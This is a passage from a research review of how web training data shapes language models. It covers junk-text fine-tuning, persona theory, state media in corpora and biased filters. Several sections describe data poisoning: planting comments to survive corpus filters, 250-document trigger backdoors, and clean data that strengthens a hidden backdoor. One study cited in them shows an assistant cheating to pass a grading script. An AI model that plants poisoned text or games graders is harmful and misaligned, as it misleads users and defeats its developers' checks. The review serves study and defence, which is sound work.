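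Each training set had about 1.2 million tokens, and the share of junk was 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100%. All the models, including an original not trained on the tweets, then went through the same short instruction training.

The table shows scores for Llama 3 8B, the most strongly affected model. The reasoning column gives accuracy on hard school science questions, and the long text column measures how well the model finds information in a long passage. The last column rates how far the model complies with harmful requests, so lower is better. Xing and colleagues added C4 and random tweets as further controls.

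| Text used for extra training | Reasoning | Long text | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Engagement: control | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Engagement: junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Content: control | 76.6 | 93.8 | 83.8 |
| Content: junk | 67.7 | 86.2 | 84.4 |

Reasoning scores fell as the share of junk chosen by engagement rose, from 72.1 with no junk to 71.2, 69.3, 64.1 and 57.2. When junk was chosen by content, scores fell only once the training text was all junk. The results for lower shares of junk are more relevant to web corpora, which contain at least some ordinary text.

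Most of the wrong answers came from the model answering without reasoning first. More instruction training helped, but even when it used 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk training, the model's reasoning score remained about 17 points below the original model's.

### How much of the damage comes from junk

Much of the damage also occurred without junk. Extra training on C4 raised harmful compliance by 13.8 points, half the 27.4-point rise from training on the short, popular tweets. Among tweets chosen by content, the high-quality ones damaged safety almost as much as the junk. Further training on nearly any text can weaken a chat model's safety training, so comparing the junk-trained model with the control isolates the effect of junk better than comparing it with the original model.

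Short length explains most of the safety result. When Xing and colleagues compared tweets by length, regardless of popularity, harmful compliance was 89.8 for short tweets and 61.2 for long ones. When they compared tweets by popularity, regardless of length, it was 71.2 for popular tweets and 64.8 for unpopular ones. Popularity affected reasoning more than length did, with a difference of 16.6 points compared with 10.0.

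The size of the effect also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. At a tenth of the usual rate, the gap in long-text scores between control and junk training fell from 18.7 points to 4.3. At ten times the usual rate, even training on the control tweets sharply lowered the model's long-text score, to 40.3.

The personality results are mixed. Xing and colleagues used a test that describes situations and asks the model to choose what to do. It scores the choices for traits such as psychopathy on a scale from 0 to 100:

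| Model | Psychopathy, original | With control tweets | With short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Only Llama 3 changed greatly, and about half of its rise also occurred with the control tweets. When junk was chosen by content, its score was 25.8 with no junk, 9.3 at 80% junk and 46.1 at 100%, so it did not change consistently as the share of junk increased. Some traits improved, and Llama 3 became more agreeable after training on junk chosen by content than after training on the high-quality tweets.

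Xing and colleagues repeated the main comparison across models and got more consistent results for reasoning than for safety. Harmful compliance was 20.8 points higher after training on short, popular tweets than on control tweets for Llama 3 8B, but only 1.2 points higher for Qwen2.5 7B. A 70-billion-parameter Llama's score on the hard science questions fell from 57.8 to 52.7, but that test had no control tweets, so extra training alone might explain the drop. The same team ran all of these tests, so the results are weaker support than an independent replication would be.

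Xing and colleagues also reversed the usual order of training by giving the tweets to models that already had safety training. Their results are therefore most relevant to developers who update a finished model with fresh web text. They are weak evidence about how a small share of junk in a large pretraining corpus affects a model.

### The assistant as one of many characters

The persona selection model is one theory of why training text affects a model's conduct on unrelated questions. It holds that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant (summarised in Costa and Vicente, 2026, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*).

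The theory follows fairly naturally from the training loss. Minder and colleagues describe a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's texts. A post that begins with abuse will probably continue that way, so a model predicts text better if it can infer what kind of person wrote it. On this view, post-training assembles the assistant from characters the model can already simulate.

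If this is right, casino advertisements teach a model to imitate a casino promoter. This does little harm unless post-training gives the assistant some of the promoter's traits, or a prompt leads the model to imitate the promoter again. Deleting the advertisements would reduce both risks, but post-training that firmly establishes a different character for the assistant might also reduce them.

The best-known evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. Costa and Vicente trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from 93.3 to 41.9 out of 100. After training on secure code, the score was 93.6. They cite Wang and others, who found a pattern inside a model that is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening this pattern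 increased the misalignment, and weakening it reduced it, which links characters in pretraining text fairly directly to later conduct.

But selecting a worse character can't explain all the effects of harmful training. Costa and Vicente asked models to answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings in 19% of its answers before training on insecure code and in 73% after. Repeated answers from the same character also became less consistent. They conclude that harmful training can also damage a model's ability to simulate distinct characters. Training on secure code raised the share of extreme ratings to 48%, so some of this damage comes from extra training of any kind.

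### Whether values from pretraining text last

A 2025 study by Tice and others suggests that the values in pretraining text have a lasting effect on a model. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), the study found that pretraining on documents that describe AIs as aligned or misaligned pushes a model in the same direction, and that the effect survives post-training. Placing the documents near the end of pretraining worked somewhat less well. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic similarly found that documents about the company's principles for its Claude models, and stories of AIs behaving well, improved the conduct of older versions.

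Minder and colleagues tested the timing more closely. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and inserted comments into about 10% of the documents. In these comments, an assistant reflects on the text in the first person, following a written set of values. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the training text. Some models received them throughout pretraining, some only in its last stage, and some at both times. All models then went through the same post-training.

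Models that received the comments from the start followed the written values best. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, they ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while all the other models favoured learning and creativity. They also chose the risky option less often. Starting early instead of late improved that measure by about 4 points for a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens and 19 points for the larger one. For resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, adding comments only in the last stage worked at least as well as adding them from the start.

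Minder and colleagues also trained one model that did not learn from the documents their classifier had flagged as harmful, which made up 5.5% of tokens. This model did not show the shift in values or the safer choices that the early comments produced, and it was less resistant to jailbreaks than every model that had received comments. Removing harmful text therefore did much less than adding text about good values. But every model was post-trained on answers that a generator had written to follow the same values, which may have hidden some of the benefit of removal.

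The early comments worked well only when post-training presented the assistant as the same character. With ordinary post-training answers, much of the benefit disappeared. This fits the persona account and means that values learned in pretraining may have little effect on an assistant if post-training presents it as a different character.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that values added late in training can fade quickly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers about the same subject. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. The comparison is also uneven, because the model trained on documents had about 27 times as many tokens to learn from.

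These results don't necessarily conflict. Brazilek and Tidmarsh added a few million tokens to a finished model, while Minder and colleagues spread their comments through hundreds of billions of tokens from the start. Web spam is more like the comments in that it appears throughout pretraining. But it rarely describes how an AI assistant should behave, so post-training may be less likely to connect it with the assistant.

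### What this implies for spam and adult advertising

None of these experiments isolates commercial spam or adult advertising. The nearest case is the content-based junk of Xing and colleagues, which mixes promotional tweets with conspiracy theories and clickbait. They say their data can't separate the effects of different kinds of content. The text that Longpre and colleagues filtered out as toxic and the harmful documents of Minder and colleagues probably include some pornographic advertising, along with much else.

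The results on toxic posts probably apply best to abusive adult text. They are a poor guide to the effects of polite advertisements for casinos or fake medicines. A model trained on those might recommend a bad product in a friendly tone, and Perspective would score that answer as harmless. Tests of whether a model will help with a crime would also miss the problem, because the user has asked for nothing harmful.

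Adult advertising could also affect how a model describes people. It often labels women by nationality or ethnicity, so training on it could make sexual words more probable after a phrase such as "Japanese women", even in a question about work or travel. The removal experiments don't show whether this happens, because they removed adult advertising together with other harmful text and didn't measure sexual content about particular groups. The adult phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary are not evidence of it either, since a model can have a token for a phrase without associating a whole nationality with sex.

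The amount of junk is another reason for caution. Li and colleagues saw effects on toxicity when 4chan posts made up 5–25% of the training data, and Xing and colleagues used mixtures with at least 20% junk tweets. A filtered corpus will usually contain much less adult advertising than that. But even when spam is a small share of a corpus, it can supply most of the text on a rare topic. If nearly every page about a certain loan company is an advertisement, a model will learn about that company mostly from advertisements.

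A direct test would be affordable, since Li and colleagues trained each of their models in less than 12 hours on 16 H100 processors. A developer could use their design with casino and adult advertisements in place of 4chan posts, keeping the clean text constant. As a control, the developer could train one more model with an equal amount of extra ordinary text instead of the advertisements. The tests should start with advertisements at 1% or less, because filters are likely to leave behind amounts in that range. After identical post-training, the developer could ask each model how to pay off a debt, which websites it recommends, and what women from different countries are like. Testing the models before post-training as well would show whether post-training removed an effect or there was none to remove.

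## Text planted on other people's sites and in networks of copied articles

Spammers mostly write for search engines, and their text ends up in training data by accident. Other people may plant text hoping a model will learn from it, a practice researchers call data poisoning. Comment sections let them do this on sites they don't own, and networks of copied articles let them repeat one claim at many web addresses. This works only if the text survives corpus cleaning and then changes the model that people use.

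### How many planted comments reach a corpus

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment survives. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each probability covers only the pages that got through the step before it. The researchers found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot. They replaced comments in the stored copies with question-and-answer passages averaging 37.5 words, and posted nothing on real sites. They then ran the extractor Resiliparse on the altered copies, and it kept 71.9% of the passages.

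Next came the filters from Olmo 3. Simple rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the English filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder, which makes 5.5% overall. The result is:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013

Out of a million crawled pages, 34,000 have comments, about 24,400 still contain the planted text after extraction, and about 1,300 (0.13%) remain after filtering, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

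Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia makes up a smaller share, 0.067%, of the documents in Dolma 3, the training corpus for Olmo 3. But the 0.13% figure for affected pages is a share of the raw crawl. Filtering discards most of the crawl, so these pages could make up well over 0.13% of what is left.

On the other hand, the estimate assumes that someone posts a comment on every page that has them and that nobody deletes those comments. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% accepted comments from visitors without an account. If the same share applied to the main sample, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%. Stored HTML also doesn't show whether a site has a moderator or a spam filter, so the true rate could be lower still.

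The filters' decisions seem to depend much more on the surrounding page than on the comment, as one would expect from filters that score whole documents. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not far above the 5.5% for pages with planted comments. Rewording the planted text in response to the filters' results did not significantly increase how often it passed.

### Why most automated advertising stays out

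Programmatic advertisements, which an automated auction places on a page as a visitor opens it, almost never get into a corpus because Common Crawl stores the HTML that a server sends and doesn't run the code that fetches the advertisement. Graf and colleagues examined about 1.06 million advertising slots in stored pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

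Running the code reveals little useful text. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, 76% of the slots held a separate framed page whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but a manual check found only Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code.

The casino and adult advertising in web corpora must therefore come mostly from text in the page's own HTML, such as comments, hidden links, footers and paid articles. The near-zero count does not include sponsored articles, affiliate links or advertisements that publishers place themselves.

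### Planted opinions mostly fade after post-training

Graf and colleagues tested how surviving comments affect a model by writing passages that favour Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they mixed 40 passages into Dolma 3 web text and trained models of five sizes. For each of 20 new passages, they then compared the probability the model gave the text with the probability it gave the same text with the names swapped. A model without a preference would favour the planted brand about half the time.

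The table shows how often the models favoured the planted brand when planted text made up 0.01% of training tokens. The clean models had the same training without that text.

| Parameters | Base, clean | Base, planted | Post-trained, clean | Post-trained, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 64.8% | 56.5% | 62.0% |
| 150 million | 53.2% | 69.2% | 55.1% | 60.4% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 68.4% | 54.8% | 57.7% |
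| 709 million | 52.1% | 69.8% | 53.5% | 56.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 71.2% | 51.3% | 54.6% |

In the largest base model, the planted text raised the preference from 52.5% to 71.2%. After instruction training on ordinary chat and safety examples, the gap between models trained with and without the planted text was only 3.3 points. With so few test passages, a gap of that size could be chance. The gap also did not grow steadily with the amount of planted text. It was 2.3 points with a tenth as much and 2.6 points with ten times as much.

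The smallest model kept more than half of its shift, and the largest kept less than a fifth. This trend may not continue in the models people use, which are far larger than any in this test. The test also measured probabilities, not whether an assistant recommends a Citroën when asked which car to buy.

In the base models, the amount of planted text seems to have mattered more than its share of the training data. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so 0.01% of the smallest model's data was about 260,000 tokens, and 0.001% of the 709-million-parameter model's data was about 284,000. The shifts were similar, at 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the planted text made up a ten times smaller share of the larger model's data.

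### Why 250 documents can be enough for a trigger

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

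At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. A second backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German, also depended on the number of planted examples rather than their share of the data.

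Clean text gives little protection because it doesn't contain the trigger. The model learns what comes after the trigger only from the planted documents, however large the rest of the corpus is. A planted opinion about a car brand, by contrast, competes with every other passage about that brand. Suppose a model simply learned how often pages rate Citroën above Renault, and 250 planted pages did. Those pages would be half of the evidence if 250 other pages rated Renault higher, but only 1% if 24,750 did.

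Post-training is also more likely to weaken a planted opinion than a backdoor, because it covers many ordinary questions but probably never includes a trigger the developers don't know about. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, but they found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German one.

The 250-document figure is therefore a poor guide to how much text it takes to change a model's output about a well-known company. For a company that few other pages mention, 250 documents could have much more influence.

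Graf and colleagues combine the figure with their own estimate of a 0.13% survival rate, which means an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 comments into the corpus. But Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37.5-word comment is probably about 50. Nobody has shown that 250 comments of that length would create a backdoor.

### How clean data can strengthen a backdoor

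Clean data can even make a backdoor work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German.

They then added 100,000 similar lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy of the model trained on the mixture answered 72% of ordinary questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it didn't.

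Their explanation is that the poisoned lists don't show whether the German habit belongs to the number task or to the name, since the two always occur together. Training tends to link it to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, so the habit doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the habit, which leaves the name as the better explanation. A simple regression model gives the share of the habit that carries over to prompts containing the name:

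L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task (a) and to the name (c). With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the result for 5,000 poisoned lists alone is 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean lists raises it to 0.76, while adding any amount of unrelated text leaves it at 0.03.

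Clarke and colleagues saw the effect in several other settings. In one, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on tasks under a prompt that asked it only to pass the grading script. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. The rate rose to 15.7% when four fifths of the training examples were clean answers under a normal prompt.

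A developer who checks data in batches might train a small model on a suspicious set of pages, see nothing wrong and add the pages to the corpus, where contrasting text makes a backdoor appear. Clarke and colleagues tested only an image classifier and the fine-tuning of two small language models, so the effect may differ in pretraining. A web corpus already contains plenty of contrasting text, as did the pretraining data of Souly and colleagues, so adding more may make no difference.

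### State-scripted news in Chinese web text

Governments can spread copied text on a much larger scale than someone who posts comments. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied news that the Chinese state scripts or selects. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX for long word sequences from 530,694 newspaper articles traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology. CulturaX is an open corpus made largely from Common Crawl.

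About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese pages (1.64%) matched, which is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Between 3% and 24% of pages that mention political leaders or institutions matched, depending on the search term. Only 12% of the matching pages were on known government or news sites, so a blocklist of those sites would leave most of this text in the corpus.

To test the effect of scripted articles, Waight and colleagues further pretrained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Chinese text, then gave it standard post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news about the same topics and dates had a smaller effect, as did random Chinese web pages. Some of the shift therefore comes from Chinese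 text in general, but the scripted articles add to it.

Unlike most of the brand preference, this shift was still visible after post-training, perhaps because the post-training was in English and did little to change the model's answers in Chinese. Llama 2's earlier training data contained relatively little Chinese, and the new articles were added at the end of pretraining, so the experiment probably overstates the effect the same articles would have in a large mixed corpus.

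The evidence about commercial models is less direct. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive 20-word phrases from this news when given the first ten words, so they had very likely trained on some of it. When GPT-3.5 answered questions about Chinese politics in both languages, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about half the time on other topics. But the comparison can't fully rule out another explanation, that people who write in Chinese favour the government more even outside state media.

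Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their language, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free, though this is only a correlation. Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, repeated the main tests on newer models and found that the pattern persisted, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers and much more memorization of the phrases. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* (2026), based on the same research, shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5.

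State text can also make up a larger share of training data because other text disappears. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted pages in FineWeb and FineWeb2 from state-linked media, which include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Among the English pages they counted, the share from outlets under state control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The steepest rise began in late 2024, probably because independent outlets started to block crawlers.

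Over the same period, state-linked media fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages. State-controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages, so the main change was the loss of independent outlets. These figures apply a 2025 classification to every year, but a 2022 classification shows a similar rise in the state-controlled share of state-linked pages, from 33% to 82%. The problem is more serious in small languages. State-linked media supplied 17.8% of all Uyghur pages, more than half of them from state-controlled outlets.

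### The dispute over the Pravda network

Waight and colleagues think the influence they found has so far been unintentional. The best-known case of suspected deliberate influence is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". A month later, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

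The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* says the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that they enter the training data of major chatbots. NewsGuard's result doesn't establish that the articles enter training data, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat an article published that morning without having trained on it. Articles that reach a chatbot through search need different remedies from those that reach it through training.

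*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit from April 2025, found much lower rates. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions about false Kremlin claims, repeatedly and from two countries. Of 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning. All the citations were in answers to narrow questions that closely matched the network's own stories, and none were in answers about widely debunked claims. The researchers concluded that the main cause was data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. They also criticised NewsGuard for not releasing all of its questions and for counting as disinformation some answers that had flagged a claim.

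The results depend heavily on the questions asked. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models with web search on topics chosen because they had little mainstream coverage. Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. A user who asks about well-covered news would presumably see far fewer such claims, so neither 5% nor 70% is a general rate.

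Data voids and deliberate planting are compatible explanations. Lawfare describes how a claim repeated on enough fringe sites can fill a void, after which AI systems pick it up. For example, someone can invent a story that no newspaper covers and publish the only articles about it.

A larger study suggests that chatbots rarely cite the network itself. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants around Latvia's parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network made up only 1% of the citations of such sources, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions.

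Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants choose sources. The hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't explain most of these citations. The answers were generally factual, so a citation count is a poor measure of how many falsehoods voters read.

All of this evidence concerns live search and does not show whether the network's articles have changed any model through training. Researchers could test this as Waight and colleagues did, by turning search off and asking models to complete phrases that occur only on the network's sites. They could also count the network's pages in open corpora before and after deduplication, which should remove many of the closer copies.

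### Defences against planted text

Graf and colleagues propose three defences in the data pipeline but did not test them. The most direct is to treat comments separately from the rest of the page. An extractor could drop all comments, or filter them separately so that a bad comment no longer gets through because the article is good. Separate filtering is better for question-and-answer sites, where the replies matter most.

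A second option is to check provenance, for example by giving less weight to pages that accept text from anyone without an account. For copied articles, this usually means checking against a list of domains. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the paper for a multilingual model, describes removing domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. The model's developers also filter Russian-language pages by topic, because Russian law suppresses dissenting views on some subjects. Domain lists miss copies on other sites, as the 12% figure for Chinese state news shows. Matching long phrases against a collection of known articles would find many of those copies, but it would also catch legitimate articles that quote the originals at length.

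Developers can also compare copies of a page from successive crawls and flag text that visitors have added in between. The same comparison could expose links that an intruder has hidden on an old page. However, it requires an earlier copy of the page. Active forums also gain new comments all the time, so a change is a better reason to inspect a page than to delete it.

Website owners can stop some planted text before crawlers collect it by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating comments. Graf and colleagues found WordPress on 85% of the pages with comments that they counted, so safer default settings in WordPress could help a great deal.

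Rewriting pages with a language model removes some kinds of planted text more reliably than others. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase several hundred pages that contained planted passages. Random characters remained on 1.2% of the pages and a trigger phrase on 6.7%, but claims that one brand is better than another remained on 65.3%. Paraphrasing is supposed to preserve a page's meaning, including any fluent false claims.

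None of these measures controls what an assistant finds through live search. For that, the Global Disinformation Index proposes that search tools exclude sites run by hostile states, using a regularly updated list. To find out whether the training data itself is at fault, a developer should turn search off and test a model trained on the full mixture, since suspect pages may look harmless on their own.

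## Whose writing the filters remove

Every method of cleaning a corpus also removes some good pages, and the losses can fall mainly on a few groups of writers. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000,000 mainstream pages, 5% of them spam, and 20,000 pages from a small community, 30% of them spam. A filter catches 95% of the spam in both groups. It wrongly removes 2% of the good mainstream pages but 15% of the good community pages, perhaps because its training examples of good text were mainstream.

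| | Mainstream | Community |
|---|---|---|
| Good pages before filtering | 950,000 | 14,000 |
| Good pages removed | 19,000 | 2,100 |
| Good pages left | 931,000 | 11,900 |
| Spam pages before filtering | 50,000 | 6,000 |
| Spam pages left | 2,500 | 300 |
| Spam as a share of what is left | 0.3% | 2.5% |

The community loses more than a seventh of its good pages and still has nine times the mainstream's spam rate. The filter would have to catch about 99.5% of the community's spam to bring its spam rate down to 0.3%, and a stricter setting would normally remove more good pages too.

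Two common checks would miss that the filter removes a larger share of good community pages than of good mainstream pages. Checking the overall removal rate would show a loss of only 2.2% of good pages, because most good pages are mainstream. Reading a sample of the removed pages would show that 29% of the mainstream ones and 27% of the community ones were good, so the filter would seem equally fair to both. Detecting the difference requires counting each group's good pages before filtering.

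Few studies do this. Most report how many pages a filter removed from each group, but not how many of those pages were good.

### The word list behind C4

C4's developers dropped pages using a list of obscene words that was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "sex" and "porn".

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version built without the word blocklist. The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed pages were, on average, over three times as long as those that stayed, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

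The researchers grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary. Largely sexual groups made up only 31% of the pages, and other groups dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Among the identities they searched for, sexual orientations had the strongest association with removal. But in samples of 50 removed pages, only 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. The list therefore removed more pornography and abuse than inoffensive writing on these subjects, but, as in the worked example, these shares don't show what fraction of the inoffensive writing it removed.

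Dodge and colleagues also estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets. The list removed 42% of the pages that the model classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. The size of this gap depends on how well a model trained on tweets recognises dialect on web pages.

### School newspapers and GPT-3's classifier

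A quality classifier can favour some groups even without a list of forbidden words, because it gives higher scores to pages that resemble its reference set. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. They then compared the average scores of 968 of the schools with local statistics.

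Schools in fully rural counties scored 6.9 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 100, than otherwise similar schools in fully urban ones. Doubling local home values added one point, and so did quadrupling the number of pupils. Each effect is small, but by the study's estimates, a rural school would score about 12 points below an urban one if it also had a quarter as many pupils, local home values a quarter as high, and a share of college-educated adults 40 percentage points lower.

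Together, the local statistics explained only 14% of the variation between schools. An article's subject could matter much more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food.

The classifier also failed to distinguish reliable from unreliable news outlets. When Gururangan and colleagues tried it on essays from an English proficiency test, the essay question predicted the classifier's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored highest. These results give no reason to think the classifier would be good at rejecting a fluent sales pitch.

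### Ten filters on 10.3 million websites

Many websites have an "about" page on which the owner describes themselves. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected these descriptions from 10.3 million sites in Common Crawl, along with one other random page from each site. They extracted the owner's interests, occupation and location from the description and ran ten filters on the other page. The table shows how many pages Gopher's rules removed:

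| | Removed least | Removed most |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% |
| | Insurance, 20% | Furniture and jewellery, 42% |
| Occupation | Counsellors, 16% | Jewellery designers, 42% |
| | Executive coaches, 17% | Illustrators, 38% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |

Filtering rates differ much more between topics and occupations than between regions. Pages from the topics that filters often removed tended to list product names or specifications, and much of their original content seems to have been pictures. A crawl stores an illustrator's captions without the drawings, so the text left for the filter may be poor even when the site is good.

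Quality classifiers scored pages from some occupations higher than others. If scores were unrelated to occupation, keeping the top-scoring tenth of all pages would keep about 10% of each occupation's pages. A classifier trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to kept 43% of game developers' pages. With a classifier trained on GPT-3's mix of reference texts, removing the lowest-scoring tenth removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower.

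Nearly all the filters kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations' pages. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because organisations can pay editors. Gopher's rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and many belonged to shops.

Language identification had the clearest regional effect. One identifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, although every page in the study had already passed a looser English test. The removed pages included English pages full of local names and pages with a second language, such as an English page with a Chinese translation beneath it. Asian pages still scored lower when the researchers controlled for topic and length. The researchers found no significant link between a country's scores and its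 economic output.

These removal rates don't measure how often the filters make mistakes. Many of the removed shop pages may have been worthless for training, but removing a bilingual page that contains good English is easier to call a mistake.

### African American English, or lists of rappers

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for African American English in 12 corpora with the same dialect model that Dodge and colleagues had used. The model labeled 0.18% of pages as African American English in RedPajama-v2, which is only lightly filtered, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a share 200 times smaller.

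Deas and colleagues then had three native speakers, all with some training in linguistics, read 1,054 of the C4 pages the model had picked out. The readers found features of African American English on 45% of the pages to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but on only 23% of those to which it gave 0.9 or more. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. Raising the threshold usually gives a cleaner sample, but here it made the sample worse.

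This makes the 42% removal rate for C4's word list less reliable. If only 450 of every 1,000 pages the model picked out were real examples, a list that removed 420 of the 1,000 could have removed anywhere from none to 93% of the real pages. Grammar provides better evidence that some real writing was lost. Deas and colleagues used a second program to detect 17 constructions that rarely appear in keyword lists, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". C4's word list made all 17 rarer.

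The team also compared how 16 filters scored African American English and White-aligned English in RedPajama-v2, and 13 scored the African American English pages lower. But the test used only pages with a dialect probability of at least 0.8, and readers had found real features of African American English on fewer than a third of the C4 pages in that range. Some of the gap may therefore come from filters correctly rejecting keyword lists. The African American English pages were also about a third shorter, and Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all the classifiers they tested gave longer pages higher scores.

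A further test used interview transcripts, tweets and hip-hop lyrics to avoid the dialect model's errors on web pages. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest. Everyday speech of this kind is rare on the web, so less strict filters alone wouldn't add much of it to a corpus.

Even pages with genuine features of the dialect may not come from its speakers. The readers thought 51% of such pages in C4 were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and most of those didn't seem to have a human author. Some of the rest were social media posts by companies imitating the dialect to sell something. A developer who kept every page with these features would add marketing copy to the corpus as examples of how Black Americans write.

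### What developers disclose

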